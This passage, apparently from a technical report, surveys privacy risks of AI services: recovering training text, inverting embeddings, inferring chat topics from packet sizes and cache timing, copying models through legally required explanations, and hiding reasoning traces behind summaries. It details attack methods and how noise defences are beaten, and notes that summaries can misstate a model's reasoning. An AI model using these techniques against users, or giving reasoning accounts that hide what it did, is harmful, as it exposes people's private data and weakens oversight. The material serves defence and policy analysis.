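For a famous line that the model would complete 40 per cent of the time anyway, a strict ε of 0.1 still allows it to do so up to 42 per cent of the time. For a random password with a *p*₀ of one in a billion, a loose ε of 5 allows a probability of only about one in 7 million. The password is therefore much harder to extract than the famous line, even though its guarantee is weaker.

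How much this matters depends on what the provider wants to prevent. A sentence the model would have produced without Ann's medical record reveals almost nothing about that record. But a publisher can still object to the famous line, because the API reproduces it regardless of the reason.

Low membership scores can be similarly misleading. Many membership tests adjust for how predictable a text is, so they can miss a predictable passage that the model recites easily. The study found that these tests were only weakly related to extraction risk. It also found that models sometimes reproduced text that was not in their training data. Most of these passages were short, which is another reason to require long matches as proof of memorisation.

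### Remedies at the output and in training

An output filter compares the model's answer with a list of protected texts and blocks the answer if it matches one. This works best for long copies of known works. When Gemini's filter detects text from a book, the API returns an empty answer and a notice that it blocked a recitation. Ahmed and colleagues still extracted most of a novel from the model. Filters are less useful for personal data because they can detect a phone number but can't easily distinguish a private number from a shop's.

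Filters can also leak information. According to Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, Gemini's notice gives the book's title and where the matching text begins and ends. Anyone who receives it learns that Google has the book's text on file for comparison, though this doesn't prove Google trained the model on it. A provider could avoid the leak by returning the same general message for every blocked answer.

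Hiding token probabilities mainly makes membership inference harder. It also removes some information that helps attackers extract training data, but they can still use the model's text. Liu, Evans and Xiong measured how much of a collection of books an attacker could extract from Llama-3.1-8B within about four billion attempts per passage. The share was 20 per cent for the original model, 0.4 per cent after assistant training and further training against reciting sources, and 0.03 per cent when they also restricted what the API returned. Most of the improvement therefore came from training, though hiding probabilities also helped. If the provider offers fine-tuning, customers may be able to undo some of the protection that training added.

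Developers can reduce memorisation itself by removing duplicates from the training data, but a rough clean-up achieves little. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each had memorised an estimated 6.76 million or more different passages. The version trained without duplicate documents copied training text in 0.60 per cent of its output, slightly more than the other version's 0.55 per cent. The researchers attribute this to a method of removing duplicates that was too coarse to catch all the repeated text. Liu, Evans and Xiong add that removing near-copies can make the remaining text more distinctive, which may make it easier to extract.

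Of these remedies, only training with differential privacy provably limits membership inference, whichever fields the API returns. It also protects secrets that nobody could otherwise guess, but it does less for predictable or repeated text. In the GPT-2 experiments, it reduced extraction, but making the guarantee much stricter helped only a little more, especially for ten-token passages.

A hospital that trains a model on patient records should consider differential privacy first. A company worried that its model will recite novels would benefit more from carefully removing duplicates from the training data and filtering the model's output. Neither can rely on hiding the model's probabilities, because the text customers receive can itself reveal training data. The safest choice for especially sensitive records that the product doesn't need is to leave them out of the training data.

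## Users' text recovered from embeddings and response timing

Customers send AI services medical notes, contracts and personal questions. Other people can sometimes recover this text from a stored embedding, or from the size and timing of the packets that carried the reply, without seeing the prompt or the reply itself. A provider cannot withhold the embedding, because it is what the customer bought. Providers can disguise the packets without changing the reply, but doing so uses more bandwidth or slows the response.

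### What an embedding API sells

The list of numbers that an embedding API returns, called a vector, has the same length for every text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers for a single word or a whole page. Developers train these models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Programs usually measure the similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

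cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The vector (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, with (4, 3) and zero with (−4, 3). A hospital that has embedded its notes can use this measure to search for "trouble breathing at night" and find a patient who "wakes up gasping", although the phrases share no words.

Many companies keep their vectors in a database run by another firm. The customer sends only vectors, and the database returns the positions of the matching documents, which the customer then looks up. Although nobody can read a vector directly, it has plenty of room to hold the text. A passage of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 contains at most 32 × log₂ 32,000, or about 479 bits, while 768 numbers stored at 32 bits each can hold 24,576 bits.

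The customer who requested an embedding already has the text, so the risk is that someone else, such as a hacker or an employee of the database firm, obtains the vector and recovers the text from it.

### Recovering text by guessing and correcting

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered text from embeddings with a method called Vec2Text. They trained a language model on millions of texts and their embeddings to guess a text from its embedding. They then embedded the guess and gave the difference between its embedding and the target to a second model, which they had trained to correct the text. Each correction tends to bring the two embeddings closer. If they match exactly, the guess is almost certainly right, because different texts rarely have the same embedding.

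One target was a sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess, which had a similarity of 0.85 to the target, gave the right name but the wrong birthplace and date of birth. The fourth version matched the target exactly.

The table shows how often Vec2Text recovered a text exactly. For the last column, Vec2Text kept several candidates at each step instead of one.

| Embedding model and text | Average length | First guess | 50 corrections | 50 corrections, several candidates |
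|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (an open model), Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 0 per cent | 40.6 per cent | 92.0 per cent |
| OpenAI's ada-002, web pages | 32 tokens | 0 per cent | 14.8 per cent | 60.9 per cent |
| OpenAI's ada-002, web pages | 81 tokens | 0.6 per cent | 3.4 per cent | 8.0 per cent |

Longer texts are much harder to recover exactly, but an inexact reconstruction can still reveal a great deal. For the 81-token passages, the best versions scored 84 out of 100 on a measure of shared tokens. The tests stopped at 128 tokens, and customers often embed longer passages.

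Morris and colleagues also tried Vec2Text on hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only the notes that contained a name. Vec2Text recovered 26 per cent of the notes exactly and 89 per cent of the full names. It made more mistakes with specialised medical terms, but a name and a rough idea of the treatment may be enough to blackmail a patient.

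Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the original study's main experiments and got similar results, including an exact recovery rate of 94 per cent, compared with 92 in the original. They found that Vec2Text works best on texts about as long as those it was trained on. A version built for 128 tokens recovered only 4.8 per cent of 32-token passages. It also recovered 36 per cent of easy passwords from their OpenAI embeddings, 22 per cent of medium ones and 4 per cent of hard ones. A company that embeds support tickets containing passwords may therefore be storing those passwords in recoverable form.

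More recent commercial embeddings are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 47.4 per cent of health questions and requests, 24.5 per cent of general ones and 9.8 per cent of code snippets from the OpenAI vectors. The Mistral figures were 31.6, 18.5 and 7.0 per cent.

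These rates are lower than those from 2023, but Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and kept one candidate at a time, so the newer models are not necessarily safer. The figure for health may be high because of stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", and it doesn't show how well the attack would work on patient records.

### Attacks that need less preparation

Vec2Text needs a separately trained model for each embedding model. Elaasar and Lopes trained theirs for the OpenAI vectors in about 61 hours on five graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, which avoids this per-model training. An ordinary language model proposes ways to continue a sentence, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. The attack takes about 30 seconds per e-mail on one processor.

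The results are less exact but still revealing. From the embedding of an e-mail congratulating someone on becoming a managing director, ZSinvert produced a garbled sentence that mentioned the congratulations, the promotion and the initials MD. GPT-4 judged that between 82 and 92 per cent of the reconstructed e-mails, depending on the embedding model, met the low bar of leaking "any information" about the original.

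Both methods require the attacker to query the embedding model that produced the vectors, but using a private model or keeping the choice of model secret may not be enough to prevent recovery. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that translates vectors from an unknown model into those of a known one, even if the attacker has no text embedded by both models.

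The method relies on different models arranging meanings in similar ways. If notes about asthma lie close to notes about bronchitis in one model, they probably do in another, even though the numbers are completely different. Jha and colleagues trained a translator to meet three conditions:

- Translated vectors must look like real vectors from the known model.
- Translating a vector there and back must return it to roughly where it started.
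- Vectors that were close together before translation must stay close together.

The researchers tested the translator on batches of 8,192 Wikipedia-based texts. For most pairs of text embedding models, more than 90 per cent of the translated vectors were closest to the vector of the correct text. On medical records, this figure ranged from 1 to 100 per cent. They then applied ZSinvert to translated vectors from 50 company e-mails. For some pairs of models, another language model judged that the method revealed information about as many as 80 per cent of the e-mails.

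To translate vectors from an unknown embedding model, an attacker needs a large collection of them. The translator worked nearly as well with 50,000 vectors as with a million, but with 10,000 it almost never found the right match. A small firm with a secret embedding model is therefore safer from this attack than a hospital chain, which has more vectors to steal. But few firms have a secret model, and attacks on popular models require less and less training and leaked data. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a method called Zero2Text that needs no training or leaked pairs of texts and vectors, only the ability to query the embedding model.

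### Noise, rounding and encryption

Morris and colleagues tested a simple defence that adds a small random error to every number in a vector. The table shows its effect on search quality, measured from 0 to 1, and on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of words the recovered text shares with the original.

| Typical error per number | Search quality | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 |
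| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding noise of 0.01 to the vectors ruined the reconstructions and reduced search quality by only 2 per cent. But the attacker in this test had trained only on vectors without noise, and Morris and colleagues warned that an attacker who accounted for the noise might do better.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. The attacker never sees a clean vector and gets fresh noise each time they embed a guess, so both vectors in every comparison are noisy. A trained network removes part of the noise from both before they are compared. With noise of 0.01, this method scored 48.8 BLEU, or 78 per cent of the score without noise, while ordinary Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors scored 19.2. Doubling the noise reduced the new method's score only to 39.7. ZSinvert, used with the clean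 embedding model, also worked about as well at 0.01 as at 0.001.

Adding noise to an embedding may hide the text's exact wording but not its subject, if the embedding still works for search. To work, it must stay close to the vectors of texts with the same meaning, and an attacker can look for such texts by trying candidates.

Seputis and Langerak instead rounded each number in the embedding to one of 256 levels. On one collection, this reduced BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 without affecting search, but on another, BLEU fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. They did not test an attacker who had adapted to the rounding, and earlier results with noise suggest that such an attacker would recover more. A more targeted method in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) cut leakage from 60 to 19 per cent on one dataset, but also lowered a measure of usefulness from 74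 to 65 per cent. Some customers would accept that loss to protect medical notes, but probably not to protect a product catalogue.

Encrypted search hides the vectors from the database firm, but the firm can still see which records each search returns. If records 17, 204 and 981 keep appearing together, they are probably about the same subject. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) shows that a server can use these patterns to sort records into groups without reading them. The server doesn't learn what a group is about unless it can identify one of its records.

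The safest rule is to protect a vector as carefully as the text it came from. Zhang and colleagues advise companies not to store embeddings of sensitive documents with firms they don't fully trust, and to treat a leak of the vectors as a leak of the documents. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving vectors the same access controls and retention periods as the source text. If a clinic deletes a patient's notes, it should also delete the vectors made from them and check that the database erases them. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that in a common type of database, vectors can still be reconstructed after a "soft" deletion, which only marks them as deleted.

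### What packet sizes reveal

A chatbot that streams its answer sends each token as soon as the model generates it. TLS, the standard encryption for websites, adds only a fixed amount to the length of each message. Suppose the answer begins "You should see a doctor", and each token's message has 100 extra bytes. An eavesdropper sees messages of 103, 107, 104, 102 and 107 bytes, and can work out that the tokens have 3, 7, 4, 2 and 7 characters, counting the spaces before words.

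Many sentences fit any given list of token lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, give the example of "She has a … and a …", which has nearly 800,000 versions with a four-letter noun in the first gap and a five-letter noun in the second. But most of these are absurd, and chatbots often begin their answers with the same phrases. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model on a large collection of chatbot answers to turn lists of token lengths into likely sentences, using the previous sentence as context.

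They tested it on 10,000 answers from GPT-4. For 54.5 per cent of first sentences, the reconstruction was similar enough in meaning to count as having the right topic, and for 28.9 per cent it was very close. For whole answers, the figures fell to 38.0 and 5.5 per cent. Their test for the right topic was generous enough to accept a sentence about foods that help with weight loss and inflammation when the original was about foods that help with mental focus and productivity.

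Eleven of the 16 services examined, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, leaked token lengths, and three others may have done so. Cloudflare, which runs one of the services, responded by adding a random number of characters to every message.

In *Whisper Leak*, two Microsoft researchers tried to detect whether a user had asked about one chosen topic. This is simpler than reconstructing the answer, and it works even when a service sends several tokens at a time. A government could use it to find people who discuss banned political ideas, for example.

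Researchers sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on held-out versions of the question. The score reflects both the share of target conversations a classifier finds and the share of conversations it flags that are on the topic. It was above 97 per cent for 17 models. Google's Gemini models scored between 82 and 84 per cent, and the lowest score was 71 per cent, for a model from Amazon.

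Real eavesdroppers would face far more ordinary conversations than these tests contained, so the researchers estimated the results with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the chosen topic. They projected that for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms, but this projection is fragile. For four of these models, the share of correct alarms fell from 100 to about 10 per cent when the eavesdropper had to find half of the conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among some 2,300 ordinary questions would be enough to cause that drop. The experiment also covered only one topic. The results confirm the leak but don't establish that anyone could monitor a whole country with so few mistakes.

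### The price of hiding the pattern

The researchers notified the providers from June 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft then added random padding to their streams. *Whisper Leak* compares this with two other remedies, using GPT-4o mini, which was both very vulnerable and unusually hard to protect:

| Remedy | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random characters to each message | 97.5 per cent | 92.9 per cent | Slightly more data |
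| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2 per cent | 94.8 per cent | A short delay |
| Insert fake packets at random moments | 98.1 per cent | 93.3 per cent | Typically two to three times the traffic |

Padding adds little data to an answer. An average of 20 extra characters in each of 500 messages comes to 10 kilobytes, much less than a typical photo. Padding doesn't hide the timing, but timing was a weaker clue than size for most models. The Microsoft researchers judged that the padded service probably no longer posed a practical risk from current attacks, despite its score of 92.9 per cent. An attacker trying to catch one conversation in 10,000 would need a much better classifier than that score might suggest.

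Sending tokens in groups adds little delay. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a group of five delays its first token by 0.08 seconds, which few readers would notice. For most of the models tested, groups of five or more removed most of the risk. Larger groups hide more but make the text appear in bursts. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, which at 50 tokens a second is roughly one group a second. The attack still scored 83.5 per cent against it, but in the projection with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each target, fewer than one alarm in 200 was correct.

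Fake packets preserve the speed of the stream, but their protection varied by model. When the classifier used only packet sizes, they reduced its score for xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90.0 to 72.1 per cent but did not reduce it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

For the strongest protection, a provider can make all packets the same size and send them at a constant rate, which uses much more bandwidth and slows the answer down. It can also send the whole answer at once instead of streaming it. At 50 tokens a second, the user would wait ten seconds for a 500-token answer instead of seeing the first words almost immediately. An eavesdropper would still learn the answer's total length, which sometimes reveals facts such as the language of a translation.

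Random padding is a sensible default for a public chatbot, and sending a few tokens at a time adds protection with almost no downside. A program that processes medical records overnight can turn streaming off, because no one is waiting to read its output.

### Fast replies from a shared cache

Providers often cache the work of processing a prompt, because many prompts begin with the same long instructions. If customers share the cache, a fast reply can reveal what someone else has sent. Suppose a clinic's prompts always begin with the same form, followed by a patient's name. An attacker who knows the form can send it with different names and see which one gets an unusually fast reply. They can usually test each guess only once, because testing a guess adds it to the cache. Some services also reuse work for prompts with similar meanings, so the guess doesn't have to be exact.

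*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) compared response times at 17 providers for prompts that should and should not have been in the cache. It detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache among all customers. In most cases, one earlier request was enough to produce a detectable difference. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small was among the services with a shared cache, so a customer's text could leak through timing even if nobody obtained its vector. OpenAI fixed this after the researchers reported it. For the chat models Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, they found sharing only within each customer organisation, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation stated.

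DeepSeek's API reports how many tokens came from the cache. The researchers used this count to confirm that their prompts were cached, although they couldn't detect any difference in response times. If a provider shared its cache among customers and returned this count, an attacker could check for other customers' prompts without timing responses. Giving each customer a separate cache is better than hiding the count, because customers use the count to check their bills.

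Separate caches make the provider repeat some work. If 1,000 customers use the same published instructions, the provider must process those instructions 1,000 times instead of once. But most long prompts that repeat are probably a company's own instructions, which it can still reuse in its own cache. Separation therefore gives up much less of caching's benefit than turning caching off or delaying every fast reply until it looks like a slow one.

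Keeping a separate cache for each organisation may not protect an app's users from each other. If a therapy app sends all its requests through one account, its users share a cache, and one of them might be able to test guesses about what another has written. The developer can prevent this by putting a different random code for each user at the start of the prompt. The app then loses the savings from reusing its instructions across users, but each user's later messages can still use the cache.

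## Explanations of automated decisions that the law requires

A provider can usually choose whether to return a confidence score or a log-probability, but it has less choice about what to disclose when its model decides whether someone gets a loan, a job interview or a phone contract. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The company has to explain the decision in a way that helps the person without revealing enough for someone to copy the model.

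### The refused phone contract

An Austrian phone operator refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind her assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to tell her nothing more.

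Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company in 2019. The company had told CK only that it weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, which did not explain how it arrived at her score. The score it sent her was also puzzling, because it showed very good credit. The company gave no further information after the ruling, and the Vienna authorities declined to enforce it. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to disclose.

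On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in CK's position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and a company cannot avoid giving one because its model is complicated. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

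The Court suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. The company does not have to hand over the full algorithm. The Court held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

A company also cannot decide for itself that a trade secret outweighs the person's right. If it believes an explanation would reveal a secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion, because an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. In March 2025, Austria's data protection authority,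 the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment.

### What a single explanation can reveal

Suppose a lender measures income and debt in thousands of euros and approves a loan if

3 × income − 4 × debt − 50 ≥ 0

An applicant with an income of €32,000 and debts of €24,000 gets a score of −50, so the lender refuses the loan. There are two common ways to explain this decision.

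A gradient explanation shows how much the score would change if each input rose slightly. Here the score rises by 3 for each extra €1,000 of income and falls by 4 for each extra €1,000 of debt. These numbers are the model's secret weights. An applicant who also sees the score can work out the constant, and so learn the whole rule from one response.

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant whom the model would have approved. If the lender picks the closest one by straight-line distance, it reports an income of €38,000 and debts of €16,000. The shortest path to the line between approval and refusal meets it at a right angle, so the changes in income and debts (+6 and −8, in thousands of euros) have the same ratio as the weights, 3 and −4. The new point lies exactly on that line, so the applicant can calculate the threshold as 3 × 38 − 4 × 16 = 50 and recover the rule without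 seeing a score.

In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that one such counterfactual reveals the dividing line of any linear model, however many inputs it has. The result depends on how the lender measures distance. If it minimises the sum of the changes instead, there is always a closest counterfactual that changes only one input. In the example, the lender would tell the applicant to reduce their debts to €11,500, an answer that fits many different rules.

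With this kind of distance, the researchers' method needs one more query than the model has inputs, so a model with 20 inputs takes 21 queries. The 2016 attack needed the same number with exact confidence scores. The number doubles if the lender leaves a safety margin, for example by advising debts of €11,000, because the attacker then also needs an ordinary prediction for each counterfactual.

### Copying more complex models

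*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) measures how much gradients help someone copy an image classifier. It compares copies trained to match only the original's predictions with copies trained to match both its predictions and its gradients.

| Model | Images | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network | Handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
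| Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network | Photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

Gradients help an attacker because each one gives the slopes for all the inputs at once, and changes in slope reveal a unit's weights, as in the 2020 attack on neural networks. An attacker who sees only predictions has to measure the slope for each input separately, which takes hundreds of queries even for a small picture. Milli and colleagues prove that for a two-layer network with *h* hidden units, the number of gradient queries needed grows roughly as *h* log *h*, regardless of the number of inputs.

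Companies often smooth gradients by averaging them over slightly altered versions of the image, which makes the explanation easier to read. Smoothing made practically no difference to the attack. Copying a larger model can still take many queries. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, describes an attack in which the attacker had no suitable images. With gradients, making a copy with 81 per cent accuracy took 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million.

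Counterfactuals also help attackers copy nonlinear models. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) attacked small neural networks trained on data about income, reoffending and credit-card debt. Using 250 queries, each returning a counterfactual, they made copies that agreed with the originals on about 90 per cent of test cases or more. For the credit-card model, agreement was about 98 per cent, compared with 88.5 per cent for a copy trained on 4,948 ordinary predictions. The copy trained on ordinary predictions was correct 77.9 per cent of the time, about as often as a model that predicts that everyone will pay, so it had probably learned very little.

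Each counterfactual gives the copier a second example on the other side of the boundary, so the training set contains equal numbers of approvals and refusals. The attack worked less well when the copier knew nothing about the original model's training data. After 1,000 queries to the income model, such a copier's version agreed with it about 84 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent for a copier who had similar data.

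Counterfactuals can even let an attacker copy a decision tree exactly. Oksuz and colleagues report that one attack often needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 method, which maps a tree using its confidence scores.

### What explanations reveal about people

Explanations can also make membership inference easier. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that gradient-based explanations can leak significant information about training records, because they hint at how close a record is to the model's decision boundary. Label-only attacks rely on the same clue. According to Oksuz and colleagues, an explanation-based attack can work from just the variance of the values in the explanation, but its success depends on the data and on how closely the model fitted its training records.

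The evidence on counterfactuals is weaker. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who had collected many people's counterfactuals but could not query the model. On the three largest datasets, the attack's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the smallest, with 6,172 records about reoffending, it was between 0.60 and 0.69. A lender with a few thousand customers therefore has more reason to worry than one with millions.

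Some methods leak data more directly. One method in the study finds a real person in the training data who got the desired result and returns that person's record as the counterfactual. A refused applicant could then receive another customer's income, debts and age. A company should not use this method for private records, even if it removes the names.

Explanations can also expose the person who asked for them. Many companies use Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs. In the loan example, if the average applicant earns €40,000, the applicant's income contributes 3 × (32 − 40), or −24, to the score. Anyone who obtains the explanation and knows the weight and the average can calculate that the applicant earns €32,000. Oksuz and colleagues describe such an attack on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Differential privacy in training would not prevent it, because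 the attack works even if the applicant's record isn't in the training data. The company has to protect the explanation as carefully as the application.

### The cost of distorting an explanation

Newer defences add noise to explanations or remove details from them. In a comparison of 15 explanation methods that Oksuz and colleagues cite, limiting extreme values, hiding some values and adding noise reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent. The explanations lost at most 3.3 per cent of their usefulness on average. The study did not test whether the same changes prevent anyone from copying the model. In another study, a simple distortion of the explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by less than one percentage point.

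A company also has to protect every part of the response. One defence distorted confidence scores to prevent membership inference but did not change the explanations. Attacks that used the explanations still had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89.

Differentially private counterfactuals make copies of a model less accurate, in some tests almost as inaccurate as copies made without counterfactuals. But they also make the advice to applicants less reliable. If a lender would approve a loan at debts of €11,500 but noise changes the figure it gives to €13,000, the applicant may pay off €11,000 and be refused again. Random errors are also hard to reconcile with the Court's requirement that a company explain what it actually did.

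A safety margin hides the exact boundary while keeping the explanation true. A lender can tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan with debts of €11,000, even if the actual limit is slightly higher. The applicant can rely on that figure as long as the model and their other details stay the same.

### How much to tell, and to whom

Four kinds of explanation would reveal very different amounts about the lender's model:

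| Explanation | Example | Does it meet the duty? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in words | "Your debts are too high for your income" | Doubtful without more detail | Which inputs count against the applicant |
| Main factors | "Debt mattered most, followed by income" | More likely, if it also explains how they affected the result | The rough order of the weights |
| One counterfactual with a margin | "We would have approved you with debts of €11,000" | Probably, since the Court suggested this kind of information | Roughly where the boundary lies for one person |
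| Unlimited queries | A public tool that explains any invented application | It goes beyond the duty | Enough to copy the model |

Reasons given in words leak the least information, but Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting shows that they can be too vague. Most lenders would do better to name the main factors and give one counterfactual, with a margin, that changes only one or two inputs. The lender should choose changes that the applicant can make, since telling applicants that they would be approved if they were ten years younger doesn't help them.

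The right to an explanation belongs to the person whose data the company used, who may exercise it "at reasonable intervals" under the GDPR. A lender can therefore explain real decisions to the people concerned without explaining thousands of invented ones. A rival who wanted 250 counterfactuals would have to recruit 250 applicants or submit false applications, which is much harder than sending 250 requests to an open API. Aïvodji and colleagues warn that monitoring alone would probably miss so few requests, so identity checks matter more than query limits.

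*DualCF* (2022) presents an attack that requests a counterfactual and then a counterfactual of that counterfactual, to get examples from both sides of the boundary. The paper suggests generating counterfactuals in only one direction. A lender could do this by giving counterfactuals only to refused applicants, who need them most, and explaining approvals another way.

There is a good case for telling people more than this. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the company assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court argued that without such information, a company could give a false explanation and nobody would know. The court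 had reason to worry, because CK's supposedly very good score did not fit the refusal.

Aïvodji and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest company can produce fair-looking explanations for an unfair model. A single counterfactual would not expose this. CK could learn from it what would have changed her own result, but not whether people with the same finances in another district got better scores. It also gives her only one option, although some people can repay a debt more easily than raise their income. Several different counterfactuals would be more helpful, but Aïvodji and colleagues found that they also make copying the model easier.

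The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list, but it ruled that the company must explain any difference between the score it sent CK and the one that led to the refusal, and that an authority or court can examine what the company wants to keep secret. That examination protects CK only if the authority or court has the time and skill to check the model properly.

When a model is as simple as the loan example's, the lender might do better to publish the formula. Most applicants could understand it, and a rival could recover it with little effort anyway. Milli and colleagues note that applicants can more easily game a model once they know how it works. That is a fair objection if the model relies on something easy to fake, such as an address, but an applicant who pays off debts to qualify for a loan really has become a safer borrower.

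## Reasoning summaries in place of full reasoning

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much of a model's reasoning to show. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all hide the full trace and offer a summary instead. This makes their models harder for customers to check, and experiments from 2026 suggest that it only partly protects the models' abilities from being copied.

### How providers came to hide the traces

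OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from its launch in September 2024. The company said it wanted to read the traces for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate users. It thought this would work only if it didn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it didn't want to show users text that might break its own content rules. It also cited competitive advantage. Some users tried to extract the reasoning anyway. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* that OpenAI warned them they could lose access to the model, code-named Strawberry.

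Other companies were more open at first. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and whose traces anyone could read. DeepSeek also trained much smaller models on R1's output, and these performed well, which showed how much models can learn from traces. Google and Anthropic let customers read full traces in early 2025, but both switched to summaries that May.

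Providers now stress distillation more than they did in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum calls distillation from reasoning traces one of the most urgent kinds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* argued for protecting traces because they can help others reproduce the model's abilities and may contain information that the model left out of its answer.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning summaries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Claude's were the most concise and GPT-5 mini's the longest, while Gemini's were chattier and often described the model checking its work.

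### What customers lose

Developers use reasoning traces to find out why a model made a mistake. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete duplicate customer records, and it deletes 300 that aren't duplicates. The trace might show that the agent treated two people at the same address as one person. A summary might show only that the agent compared the records and removed the duplicates, so the developer would have to guess what went wrong.

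Traces can also help someone stop an agent before it does damage. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) argues that traces, though not completely reliable, often give the first sign that a process is going wrong. If customers can't see them, a bad process runs longer before anyone notices. The provider can still monitor the full trace, but it may not know what the customer wanted the agent to do.

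A summary can misstate the reasoning as well as shorten it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) warns that summaries can add things that were not in the trace and obscure important steps. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) contains an example. GPT-5.4 mini had to find the number *k* for which the vector *k***a** + **b** is parallel to **a** − 3**b**. It correctly answered −1/3, but its summary described the first step as computing "k as a + b", which makes no sense because *k* is a number and **a** + **b** is a vector.

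Customers also pay for the hidden reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, a typical GPT-5.4 mini summary had 592 tokens and was about a quarter as long as the trace. At the model's price of $4.50 per million output tokens, a trace of 2,500 tokens costs just over a cent, but an agent that runs all day may write millions of tokens. Customers can use the token count to check the size of the bill, but not whether the model used those tokens well. Outsiders can also use it to learn how long the hidden trace was.

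Hiding traces benefits customers because, according to Javaheri and colleagues, summaries reportedly keep models from revealing passwords and access keys that appear in the full reasoning.

### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to predict each token of the teacher's text from the question and the tokens before it. For a question *x* and a text of *n* tokens, training reduces

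−[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

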